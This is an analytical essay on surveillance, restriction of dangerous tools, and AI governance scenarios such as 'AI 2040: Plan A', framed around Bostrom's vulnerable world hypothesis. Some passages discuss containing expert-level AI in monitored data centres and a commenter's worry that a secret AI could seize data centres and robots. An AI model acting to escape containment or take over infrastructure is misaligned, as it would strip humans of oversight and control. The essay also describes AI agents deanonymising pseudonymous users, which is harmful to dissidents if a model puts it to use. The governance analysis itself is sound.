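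Nobody in the novel is monitoring for accidents. A cell-repairing virus might change as it passed between neighbours, in ways its designer didn't expect. Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* describes a similar laboratory accident, in which researchers engineered a strain of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice. The novel's machines go on sale in 2050, but public buildings don't get air filters good enough to contain an outbreak until fifteen years later, in 2065.

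The novelist could fix much of this without spoiling the story. Local pharmacies could run the machines, inspectors could visit government laboratories, an independent agency could test new treatments for unexpected spread, and the filters could come first. People would lose the convenience of making medicine at home but keep their health. These changes would not guarantee safety, but they would let readers see what the happy ending depended on.

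### Would abundance remove the attackers?

An author could reasonably assume that a world without poverty would have a smaller residual, but not that the residual would disappear. People with good homes, meaningful lives and excellent medical care probably have less reason to attack anybody. Of the possible motives Bostrom lists for destroying a city, abundance could weaken extortion and revenge, and better psychiatry could treat delusions. But his list also includes ideological hatred, nihilism and a wish to see what would happen, and none of these depends on being poor.

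Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because we don't know how destructive a new technology will be. If it lets an average person kill at least a million people, it may be roughly as likely to let them kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could therefore be anywhere from one to many thousands, and Bostrom treats each power of ten as about equally likely.

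A simple calculation gives a result in his range. Let *R* be the number of people who would attack, and suppose that the number of attackers needed for a catastrophe is equally likely to fall between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on. The risk is then proportional to log₁₀ *R*. Cutting the number of attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 lowers the logarithm from about 3.9 to about 3.6, so the risk falls by roughly 8%. To halve the risk, abundance would have to reduce the 8,000 to about 90, which means winning over nearly 99% of them. This result depends on not knowing how many attackers are needed. If everyone knew that a particular weapon required 5,000, going from 8,000 to 4,000 would remove the danger.

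The record of real groups also counts against relying on comfort to prevent attacks. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo sarin attack, drew its educated recruits from one of the world's richest countries. It had enough money to run chemical, biological and missile programmes, and bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium. A historian whom Nielsen quotes wrote that police raids found enough sarin to kill more than four million people. The cult had originally predicted that an apocalypse would come in 1997 and that its members would survive as a chosen few. A higher income would hardly have changed the minds of leaders who believed that. Al-Qaeda, another well-resourced organisation, also sought nuclear and biological weapons.

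Amodei makes a similar point about individuals. In passages from *The Adolescence of Technology* that Axios quotes, he notes evidence that many terrorists are at least relatively well educated, and describes most individual attackers as disturbed people whose behaviour is unpredictable and irrational. He also worries that advances in biology might one day allow attacks on people of particular ancestries, and that some people motivated by hatred would be more willing to use such a weapon.

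We can't tell from a few notorious cases how common such people would be in a contented society, but the cases do show that education and money can make a destructive group more capable without making it less destructive. Comfort would not necessarily pacify governments either, since rich states could still fear each other or want to dominate each other. Nielsen points out that many people strongly want power over others, and that colonial powers often destroyed societies out of indifference rather than hatred.

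### Objections to the hypothesis

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a blog post about an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups have been getting more dangerous. He had seen no data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes or computer hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person alone could kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of weapons' lethality over time. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors could do.

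One reader of Hanson's post replied that thieves don't pay what a weapon cost to build. The need for a large team is also less reassuring after AGI, because machines could do much of the team's work. More importantly, a past trend may give no warning of a new kind of discovery. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew naval weapons well, extrapolated from ordinary explosives and said that the atomic bomb would never go off.

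Nielsen invents a planet to show how misleading a good safety record can be. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and its deserts are made of magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. Nobody there has seen a fire, and the idea seems absurd until chemists learn to produce oxygen and an intense spark. Magnesium burns so hot that it can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so one fire could spread across the deserts. The lack of earlier fires would not show that starting one is hard, because only a tiny fraction of what is physically possible ever happens by chance. A scientist who understands the chemistry can search for the dangerous combination directly.

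Hanson's evidence counts against the claim that small groups have become steadily more destructive. It is much weaker evidence about whether a future discovery could break the pattern, which is the possibility Bostrom describes.

Hanson also warns that "bad cases make bad law". Stronger government might prevent some unlikely disasters and cause others, and it may be very hard to compare them. He thinks Bostrom should have looked for new dangers of governance as well as new benefits. Bostrom accepts that universal surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He presents the hypothesis as one reason for stronger government, which other reasons could outweigh. This defends him against a charge of recklessness, but he doesn't make the comparison Hanson describes. An author who solves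 every danger with a world government still has to make it.

Defenders of political liberty and rapid progress object that the urn also contains antidotes. A vaccine can neutralise an engineered virus, and greater wealth can pay for safety that was once unaffordable. If only one danger and its antidote remain in the urn, and people draw one ball at a time, the danger has an even chance of coming first. If they draw both together, the antidote arrives with the danger. On this view, faster and broader research could make the world safer. Governments have killed enormous numbers of their own citizens, and these critics fear that an all-powerful state might suppress the antidotes and seek out dangerous weapons to keep power.

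The argument about antidotes conflates discovering an antidote with being protected by it. A vaccine helps only the people who receive it, so it may have to reach billions, whereas an attacker may need to release a pathogen only once. The antidote also has to be cheap enough to match the threat. If protection did arrive quickly and everywhere, the technology would not be a type-1 vulnerability. Antidotes are therefore a good reason to think that the hypothesis may be false, or that dangerous periods may be short, but they don't show how to survive a period without protection. The concern about the all-powerful state is harder to dismiss, since a government built to prevent a catastrophe could cause one itself.

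Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, accepts much of Bostrom's framework but proposes two ways to reduce the danger without mass surveillance. One is to stop drawing blindly from the urn. Researchers could map possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, to show which inventions lead to which others and where the dangers lie. Ćirković compares the mapmaker to a car mechanic, who can find a fault without knowing every part in detail if he has a good mental picture of how the groups of parts work together.

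Such a map could help with foreseeable dangers, and Bostrom allows that inventors may get clues about whether a technology is dangerous before they invent it. But a mechanic works on a machine that somebody has already designed, whereas the worst surprises may come from science nobody yet understands, as the nuclear chain reaction did. Bostrom also notes that risk assessment can spread dangerous information, and a good map of the most destructive technologies would be useful to the people it was supposed to guard against.

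Ćirković also argues that membership of the apocalyptic residual can change, and that totalitarianism creates some of its members. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Oppressive surveillance could therefore add to the residual it was meant to control, and governments might respond with still more surveillance. Ćirković recommends resisting totalitarian movements and helping radicalised people to give up their beliefs.

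The idea is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for how often it happens. Aum Shinrikyo grew up in a democracy, although Ćirković could perhaps count the cult's own doctrine as totalitarian, since his definition includes ideologies as well as governments. That would make his claim harder to test. By the same logarithmic calculation, if oppression doubled the residual from 8,000 to 16,000, type-1 risk would rise by only about 8%. A highly effective police force could more than offset that increase, but a clumsy one might produce new enemies and catch few of them.

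## Worlds that watch everyone

To stop an attacker whom no punishment would deter, the police have to learn of the attack while the attacker is preparing it. In some depictions of the future, they do this by watching everyone all the time. Bostrom described such a system in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" to show what protection against lone attackers could require.

### From the camera to the arrest

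In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" round the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The Orwellian-sounding name is deliberate. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to remote computers, where AI programs work out what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. The programs pass suspicious feeds to a "patriot monitoring station", where "freedom officers" work around the clock. An officer can question the wearer through the tag, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. Police may arrest people who ignore repeated warnings. Wearers can take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles.

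The design gives people some privacy. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until an investigator needs them. Other programs and human supervisors watch for abuse by the officers.

How well mass surveillance would work depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether anyone can tell them apart from permitted activity. Someone building a bomb out of stolen uranium would be fairly easy to recognise, but someone growing a modified virus might look exactly like a vaccine researcher on camera. The software would also have to identify what they were growing.

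Bostrom assumes that watching one person could in future cost about $140 a year, based on the falling cost of cameras, data storage and computing. At that price, he calculates, watching everyone would cost less than 1% of world GDP. For eight billion people, the total would be $1.12 trillion a year. He thinks the system would plausibly save money overall, since it could nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

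In the past, police surveillance was limited by the number of people available to do it. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark quotes a former lieutenant colonel in the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, who recalled that his department could listen to only forty phones at a time, so it had to drop one citizen to add another. Software that understands speech and text removes that limit.

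AI can now do some of the detective work as well. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) tested whether AI agents could identify the owners of anonymous online profiles. The researchers took profiles whose owners they knew and had a language model remove direct identifiers, such as usernames and personal web addresses, but left in institutions, interests and the names of people the owner knew. An agent with a web search tool then tried to identify each owner. The agents could do the whole task by themselves, whereas earlier methods had needed a lot of manual work.

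This threatens anyone who relies on a pseudonym, including dissidents. It probably threatens a careful plotter less, because a plotter can avoid mentioning friends and employers. Private individuals could use the same method, since the agents needed only a leading language model and web search.

### Errors among eight billion people

Suppose the 8,000 potential attackers in the earlier calculation each make one independent attempt a year, and the authorities want a 99% chance that none succeeds. Solving (1 − *m*)⁸⁰⁰⁰ = 0.99 for *m*, the chance of missing any one attempt, gives the same limit as before, about 1.3 in a million. This limit applies to the whole process, from camera to arrest. Even perfect software would not be enough if officers wrongly dismissed 1% of real alarms.

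The longer a plot takes, the more likely the system is to detect it. If a plot takes 20 days and the system has an even chance of detecting it each day, the chance of missing it on all 20 is 1 in 2²⁰, or slightly less than one in a million. That would meet the target, but only if each day's chance of detection were independent of the others. A plotter who has found a blind spot can keep using it. If one plotter in a thousand found one, eight attacks a year would get through however long the preparations took.

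False alarms are the other kind of error. Even one false alarm a day for every 100,000 people would produce 80,000 a day among eight billion people, or about 29 million a year. With only about 22 genuine attempts a day, officers would see more than 3,600 innocent people for every attacker.

Finding the staff would be easy enough. If each alarm took an hour to review, 10,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could handle them all. Deciding what to do with the people the software has flagged is harder. Detaining all of them would mean locking up 29 million people a year, nearly all of them innocent. Investigating first is fairer, but it adds another step at which officers could let a real attacker go.

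Bostrom suggests that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. To reach even that ratio, the system would have to cut its false alarms to about 2,200 a day, or one for every 3.6 million people.

In a variation on the design, the software sends an anonymised feed to 100 randomly chosen citizens and forwards it to the authorities if at least ten of them think it needs a closer look. With 80,000 alarms a day, each person would have to review one about every 1,000 days, a lighter burden than jury service in many countries. This would take some power away from officials, but most citizens couldn't tell a dangerous virus culture from a harmless one.

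These rates are only illustrations, and an author writing about life after AGI can reasonably assume far better software than today's. Making a given program more sensitive means it misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms, while a better program could reduce both kinds of error. But even a superintelligent program needs information about what people are doing, so the author still has to explain what the sensors record.

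Freedom tags have a further weakness in a world with AGI because they monitor people rather than computers. Bostrom points out that the authorities would not need to break encryption, because the cameras would see everything users typed and everything on their screens. But the tags could miss a cyberattack that an AI system carried out with nobody at a keyboard, or the actions of a rogue AI. To catch either, the authorities would have to monitor computers as well. They would also have to protect their own computers, since an intruder who took over the classification software could hide attacks everywhere at once.

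### The same bracelet in two worlds

Tegmark puts the same surveillance device, a "security bracelet", in both a terrible world and a pleasant one. It first appears in a scenario about the head of an AI company whose aims resemble Hitler's or Stalin's. Everyone has to wear the bracelet, which continuously uploads their location, health and conversations. It gives electric shocks or painful injections for lesser offences, and kills anyone who tries to remove it without permission.

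In a later chapter, Tegmark describes a world he calls "Benevolent Dictator", where people wear the same bracelet or a more convenient implant. A superintelligent AI rules this world and aims to make people flourish. It forbids them to harm one another, make weapons or build a rival superintelligence, and detects and punishes violations so efficiently that crime has almost disappeared. People know they live under a dictatorship with extreme surveillance, and most think this is good.

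In theory, this world is well protected from human attackers, and it has no rival governments to fight wars. But the bracelet would work just as well for the dictator in the first scenario, so the residents' safety depends on the AI's goals staying good, and they could do nothing if those goals changed. Some residents already want more freedom but keep quiet because challenging the AI would be suicidal. Tegmark can tell readers that most people are content, but a visitor to such a world would have trouble checking whether this was true.

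Other imagined worlds monitor fewer people, which leaves gaps. Tegmark also describes Marshall Brain's novel *Manna* (2003), where people have brain implants that connect them to a network. The network's computers can monitor what they see and hear, and briefly disable their muscles if they seem about to commit a crime. The implants are optional, so a would-be murderer could presumably decline one. The monitoring in two of the contest entries, "Hall of Mirrors" and "Core Central", probably leaves some people out too.

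### Cameras that citizens can use

The novelist David Brin proposes that citizens should be able to watch the authorities too. *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of his book *The Transparent Society*, describes two future cities with cameras on every lamp post and almost no street crime. In the first city, only the police can see through the cameras. In the second, anyone can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters, even in the room where officers monitor the streets. A policewoman there who arrests a teenage shoplifter is careful to respect his rights because she knows that many people may be watching. The publisher's description of the book uses the term "reciprocal transparency" for this arrangement.

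Brin wrote in the late 1990s, when British towns were rapidly installing cameras. King's Lynn had put up sixty, and he reports that crime in and near the areas they covered fell to a seventieth of its earlier level. Glasgow reported a 68% drop across the city. Before-and-after figures can't show how much of the change was due to the cameras, and some offenders may have gone elsewhere. The figures also concern people who want to avoid getting caught, whereas the apocalyptic residual includes people who don't care whether they are caught.

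Brin thinks it is too late to keep the cameras out, and that laws against them would leave the state, big companies and rich criminals with hidden ones while everyone else had only an illusion of privacy. According to an encyclopaedia article on *The Transparent Society*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the idea of a transparent society a "myth" in 2008, saying it ignores large differences in power between the people who get the information. Brin rejected this description.

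Schneier's objection is serious because a citizen's film of a police officer committing a crime is useful only if a court will act on it, while the police can act on footage of the citizen straight away. Brin recognises that citizens would need real power as well as legal rights. On *DAVID BRIN's transparency page*, he asks whether what a government knows about people matters more than what it might do to them. The danger of what it might do is a good reason to watch the police, but mutual visibility alone could not create the courts and elections that make watching worthwhile.

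The second city would also do little to prevent a pandemic attack. Brin treats homes as private and bans cameras from some other indoor places, so nobody would see an attacker growing a virus in a kitchen. Opening every laboratory to public view would solve part of this problem, but viewers could learn dangerous techniques by watching. Brin's proposal is therefore more useful for restraining the authorities than for stopping a secretive attacker.

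### What governments could do with the system

Because a surveillance system takes years to build, Bostrom considers building one in advance and leaving most of its powers unused until an emergency. He accepts that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", and that it would be risky even if nobody intended to use it that way. He quotes a warning about compulsory cameras in people's homes that the authorities may switch on only with a warrant. Officials might obey that rule for many years, but the cameras would still be there when less scrupulous people took over.

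Automation makes the danger worse. Tegmark points out that human police officers may refuse an order to kill every member of some group, whereas an automated system would carry it out. Bostrom notes that rulers usually have practical reasons not to murder large parts of their population, since it would provoke revolts and wreck the economy, but AI police could suppress the revolts and robots could replace the workers. He adds that such a ruler, already secure and rich, would probably also have less reason to kill. Still, a government that killed 15% of humanity would meet his definition of devastation, and the tags would not stop it.

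Bostrom argues that if well-meaning people designed a surveillance system in a calm period, with safeguards, governments might not build a more dangerous one in a panic. This is possible, but it assumes that the safeguards would survive a crisis. He also concedes that even a system that was never abused might inspire other countries to build their own without the safeguards.

He limits his argument to acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, such as destroying a city. The law would have to impose that limit, because the same cameras and software could be used to find forbidden religious services or meetings of an opposition party. Accuracy would then be a disadvantage, because a system that missed only one or two plots in a million would be just as good at finding people planning to overthrow a dictator.

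Tegmark observes that past totalitarian states were generally unstable and collapsed, but he thinks modern surveillance could make future ones last much longer. In his "1984" scenario, a world state bans advanced AI research and survives for thousands of years. Citizens use the surveillance technology to police one another, so the state has no powerful leader whose death might bring change. Officials have deleted superintelligence from the historical record, and the few people who imagine a freer society learn to keep the idea to themselves.

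Surveillance could also do damage without a dictator. Bostrom worries that people who believe everything they say is on record would become guarded and conventional, and that an intolerant majority could force its views on everyone else. Such a society might be slow to discover its moral mistakes, because people with unpopular opinions couldn't discuss them in private.

Surveillance at home also does little to prevent war. The bloodiest conflicts in history depended on states that were good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda, and Bostrom thinks better social control could easily make conflict between states worse. Surveillance might help inspectors verify a disarmament treaty, but governments would have to agree to one first.

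Domestic surveillance also does not stop attackers abroad. If states with 1% of the world's population refused to join the system, 80 of the 8,000 potential attackers would live outside it.

### Watching for one thing at a time

Some of these objections apply more to the amount of information collected than to surveillance itself. A bomb-sniffing dog can report that a bag contains no explosives without revealing what else is in it. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the dog as an example of "structured transparency", which means controlling who can learn what, when, and what they can do with it.

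Ordinary surveillance makes this control difficult. Once someone has a copy of some information, it is hard to limit what they do with it. Useful facts also tend to come bundled with others. Police who only want to know whether a suspect was at a certain place may get a video of everyone who was there. An overseer appointed to protect the data could also misuse it, and so would need oversight too. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem.

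They divide structured transparency into five parts. Imagine a laboratory that wants to make a piece of DNA without revealing its research, and a safety agency that has a secret list of dangerous sequences:

- **Input privacy.** A computer compares the sequence with the list, but neither side sees the other's data.
- **Output privacy.** Neither side can use the answer to work out what the other is hiding.
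- **Input verification.** The agency can confirm that the sequence it checked is the one the machine will make.
- **Output verification.** Both sides can confirm that the comparison ran as agreed.
- **Flow governance.** Neither side can change the list or the purpose of the check alone.

Cryptography can already do some of this. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, though it needs a lot of computing power. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. It needs less computing power but many more messages between them. In 2020, the field still lacked the general-purpose software needed for widespread use. Trask and colleagues don't expect any tool to solve the copying problem completely.

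Bostrom thinks a surveillance system might be both effective and fairly hard to misuse if several independent bodies had to approve its operation and each official saw only what a particular decision required. This would be much safer than giving one agency all the footage. The weak point is flow governance, meaning control over who can change what the system looks for. Cryptography can require five institutions to approve a change, but it can't keep them independent, and the people behind a coup might capture all five.

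A narrow check also works only against dangers that people have already identified. A list of dangerous sequences is no help against a pathogen nobody has thought of, and an explosives detector would have missed the glass and batteries in the "easy nukes" story. Full video of everyone's life is more intrusive partly because it is more general. Investigators could search it for a new danger as soon as they learned what preparing for it looked like.

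Another way to collect less is to watch fewer people. Bostrom suggests that only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" might have to wear tags. That would spare almost everyone, but somebody has to compile the list, and if it missed 1% of the 8,000 attackers, 80 would go unwatched.

Watching selected workplaces is easier than watching everyone. Bostrom favours starting with partial measures, such as background checks for people who do certain kinds of biology, monitoring inside laboratories, better tracking of key materials and equipment, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. If only 100,000 specialists could make a dangerous pathogen, watching them instead of everyone would reduce false alarms from 80,000 a day to one, at the same false-alarm rate. It would cost $140 per specialist, or $14 million a year. Inspectors could monitor large data centres in a similar way.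 The specialists would lose some privacy at work, but everyone else could live much as they do now.

Even this smaller system has gaps. The United States already vets people who work with dangerous pathogens, but Bostrom notes that attackers can look for a country with looser rules. He also notes that the checks focus on biological samples, while information and technology are increasingly the greater concern. Attackers may also be more common among specialists than in the general population, since a group like Aum Shinrikyo can recruit scientists or send its members to train.

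Monitoring can stay this limited only while the dangerous work needs a specialist or a large, recognisable building. If cheap equipment and a capable AI model let an amateur do the same work at home, the authorities would have to extend the monitoring to homes or keep amateurs from getting the equipment and the model.

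## Worlds that restrict dangerous tools

Keeping dangerous equipment and AI models away from most people could make it unnecessary to watch their homes. Governments would control access to something an attacker needs and otherwise leave people alone. They already do this with plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which inspectors track so that they don't have to search homes for bombs.

This kind of restriction works best when few suppliers make the item and it is hard to hide, replace or copy. The chips that train advanced AI meet these conditions fairly well. Only a few companies can design them, and only a few factories can make them. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that rules for such chips would not affect phones and laptops, since Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI data centres, costs about $40,000. Linking hundreds of cheaper chips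 is a poor substitute, because delays and limited memory make each one far less useful than its raw speed suggests.

Biology is harder to control. High-security laboratories are easy to notice, and companies that make synthetic DNA can check their orders, but much of the other equipment is cheap and has innocent uses. Someone who obtains a small sample of a virus can also use it to grow more, which a thief can't do with plutonium.

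A developer can easily restrict access to an AI model kept on its own computers by turning customers away or closing their accounts. The developer loses that control when somebody else gets the weights, because copying them costs almost nothing.

### The deal in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, describes a hopeful future that depends on controlling chips. In the scenario, American and Chinese leaders agree in 2029 to stop racing towards superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The scenario assumes that the American government makes wise decisions, but other governments pursue their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. The agreement therefore has to work even though the two countries don't trust each other.

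Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to the scenario, explains how this would work. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and locate existing ones. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, which makes them hard to hide, and many of the others can be traced through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that the search would find 98.5% of existing chips. The governments then move them to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each side can send inspectors and install equipment that shows what the other side's chips are doing.

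Astral Codex Ten expects this equipment to take one or two years to develop. It was still not ready on 1 December 2026, according to David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen.

Under the deal, AI companies keep training and selling models, but only in monitored data centres and below a capability limit. Both countries raise the limit at the same time, and people worldwide can use the resulting systems. Companies must publish their research, though not their model weights, so outsiders can spot dangerous work.

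If the deal collapsed, the chips built in the meantime could make a new race faster than the old one. The United States and China therefore each put their new data centres where the other can destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

In the mid-2030s, the governments pause AI development at systems about as capable as the best human experts. Huge numbers of these systems work on alignment and most of the world's other problems. They stay inside guarded data centres, where people and AIs from rival companies and countries monitor them. Astral Codex Ten accepts that these precautions would not hold a superintelligence, so the pause comes before anyone builds one. Around 2040, once researchers are confident they have solved alignment, governments give AI systems the final say over a few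 powers such as launching nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

The authors want to use the time quickly because they don't expect the deal to last. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. A long delay would also prolong the dangers that better AI might help remove, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. But the plan allows the pause to continue if alignment is still unsolved.

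### Cancer cures and bioweapons

The pause stops AI from becoming more capable, but systems as good as the best experts could already transform biology. Astral Codex Ten warns that someone could use the technology behind a cancer cure to make a bioweapon or mirror life. In the scenario, countries therefore confine AI-driven economic growth to special zones that they all monitor closely.

The zones also keep one country from outgrowing the other. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise by 25% a year. After ten years, it would be about nine times as high, which might be enough to threaten China.

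Zones should be good at containing large machines, since patients outside can receive a drug without having the plant that makes it. They are less good at containing what scientists learn. Someone could email a method for getting a modified virus past the immune system out of a zone, and the recipient might be able to use it with ordinary laboratory equipment. Inspectors would have to control publications and conversations as well as buildings, which is hard to reconcile with a plan that relies on open AI research.

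People outside the zones can also use AI systems of expert ability, so the protection depends partly on those systems refusing to help with weapons. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post noted that the authors specify that inspectors should be 99.99% confident they have verified 99.9% of computing power, but give no comparable figure for how often refusals fail. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, thinks society can mostly manage misuse by individuals and small groups, except for bioweapons, where attack may be easier than defence.

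### The hidden 1.5%

The authors assume that a government would hide as many chips as it could and use them to train a dangerous military AI. They calculate that, with the 1.5% of chips the search missed, the government would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

One reader was baffled that a secret project would need more than ten years to reach superintelligence, when the leading companies would have been about a year away without the deal. The AI Futures Project replied that progress depends heavily on computing power. It assumes that the secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips. At the start of 2029 the world has about 200 million, roughly half of them used for AI research. The secret project would therefore have about 1/200 of the computing power that had been going into research worldwide.

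If progress were proportional to computing power, the cheats would need 200 years to do what the whole world had been doing in one. The authors' estimate is much shorter, presumably in part because the cheats could read everything that companies had to publish. The calculation can give anything from a decade to two centuries, depending on how much ideas matter, so it is an unreliable basis for a deadline. The authors more cautiously put the chance that a secret project would reach top-expert level undetected before 2040 at around 10%.

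Hidden chips also wear out. One commenter thought most would fail after about five years, which would be a serious problem for a project that couldn't buy replacements. The same commenter worried that a secret AI only somewhat better than everyone else's might work out how to seize a few per cent of the legal data centres and robots, and that it would gain much more by doing so in a country with a large robot industry.

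### Cheaper algorithms

Counting chips protects people only while dangerous AI needs many chips. Another commenter on the launch post warned that researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. Inspecting large data centres would then achieve little.

Whether inspectors could detect the training of a dangerous system depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose that training one takes a million H100s for several months. If better algorithms cut the number needed to a third every year, then after ten years it would take only 17 chips, or about $680,000 worth at $40,000 each. If the number fell by a factor of only 1.5 each year, it would still take about 17,000 chips, at a cost of nearly $700 million. Inspectors might well find 17,000 chips and their power supply, but 17 chips could be hidden in a cupboard.

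The AI Futures Project answers that Plan A deliberately slows algorithmic progress and gets most of its progress from adding chips. Companies have less reason to pay for discoveries they must share with their competitors. But publication also rewards researchers who want recognition, and a participant in the discussion says that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, has accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

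Regulating ideas could be very difficult. A sceptical commenter imagined an Indian company that publishes a harmless-sounding paper about making its chatbot smoother. The model seems subtly cleverer, but the paper omits too much for anyone to be sure why. By the time American regulators raise the matter with India, several other companies have copied the technique. The American president then has to decide whether to threaten war over a worrying score on a technical test. The commenter doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than half through regulation.

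The same commenter preferred destroying many of the existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories depend on, because governments are better at controlling physical objects. If the deal failed, rebuilding the industry might take 10 to 20 years. The AI Futures Project thought this proposal might be as good as Plan A or better. But it worried that a country with 100,000 hidden chips, which would have little advantage in a world full of chips, could have a large one if most of the others had been destroyed.

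Governments could also restrict ideas, by letting only vetted researchers see advanced work and making it a crime to pass it on. Kokotajlo is open to stricter rules if there is political support for them, but worries that they would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials both knew of a very efficient algorithm, each government could run it in secret.

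Astral Codex Ten doesn't claim that restriction could hold indefinitely. Once university-grade computers can train dangerous AI, anyone could hide enough of them, and countries that don't trust each other can no longer make a deal. Preventing that might take authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown.

### Who decides what is too dangerous

Even if the American and Chinese governments knew everything about each other's data centres, they could disagree about what to forbid. The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the scenario for having no procedure to settle such disputes. In the scenario's example, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it because a model that learns new skills after its safety tests could make those tests worthless. The American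 president and Xi Jinping shout at each other and exchange threats until Xi agrees to a ban that covers both countries.

The critic argues that international agreements are supposed to replace this kind of bargaining. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for example, is meant to allow outcomes that the balance of power alone would not produce. Under Plan A, a government that loses the argument can either give in or destroy its rival's data centres and lose its own.

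The critic argues that the threat of destruction is also less stable than with nuclear weapons. Radar can detect incoming missiles, but the sign of a dangerous AI project might be a disputed judgement by a panel of experts. A country whose economy depended less on AI might also start the destruction to gain an advantage.

The AI Futures Project replied that its authors had debated how much structure to add, and would welcome a better institution if someone designed one. They think openness and case-by-case bargaining would still be a large improvement on a secret race. This comparison is persuasive, but it does less to explain why a government would put a large part of its economy at a rival's mercy without knowing how the two would settle their disputes.

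The critic also doubts that Plan A would leave people alone. The monitoring equipment could let governments read what people ask AI systems, and in this world people use AI for nearly everything, including politics. Under the scenario's "zero data retention" rule, companies keep no record of what users ask, but this full protection covers only 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing power. Another 100 million have partial protection, and as many as 100 billion have none. Advanced models with downloadable weights are forbidden, so people could not avoid the monitoring by running one at home.

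The AI Futures Project said that Plan A would still work reasonably well if it dropped the ban on downloadable models and allowed much more private use. It also argued that surveillance would be worse if a few companies or governments controlled the best AI in secret. That may be true, but loosening these limits would weaken the plan's protection against misuse, because someone who wanted help with a pathogen would also prefer a private model.

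### Whether governments would agree

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the scenario treats a shared danger as if it were a deal that both the United States and China could accept. A government can fear superintelligence and still refuse the deal. The plan attracts China by giving its companies access to American research and time to catch up, the concessions American politicians would be least willing to make. But if the United States kept a decisive lead, China would see the deal as a way to hold it back.

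Friedman also doubts that either country could carry out its part. An American president would need Congress, the courts and the private companies that own the data centres to cooperate, while the Chinese Communist Party would have to accept inspectors and reveal military-related work. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which are important to the chip industry, would make their own demands. Inspectors can check whether a country is keeping its promises, but they can't tell whether its next leader will want to keep them. Friedman would start with narrower commitments, such as crisis hotlines, shared tests for particular dangerous capabilities and limited visits to civilian data centres.

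The authors argue that if China is falling behind, it has good reason to want a deal, because its leaders could lose everything if it loses the race. They admit that this argument weakens if China catches up or doesn't think a lead of a few months matters, though the United States might then become keener on a deal. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. This would avoid negotiating everything at once, and it might slow AI development in both countries, since Chinese developers build heavily on American progress.

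Kokotajlo and his colleagues don't expect Plan A to happen. They put the chance of it or something like it at 5–20%, and Friedman cites individual authors' estimates of 3–15%. According to Timewell (2026), the most likely outcome is "Plan D", in which the race continues, with a probability of 25–50%. Even under Plan A, Kokotajlo gives a chance of about 15% of total catastrophe. Combined with the 5–20% estimate, that puts the chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe at about 4–17%.

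The authors themselves estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years, a figure Friedman also cites. At a constant rate, that is about 6% a year, which would give the agreement roughly a one in four chance of lasting twenty years.

### Keeping AI from terrorists, or from everyone

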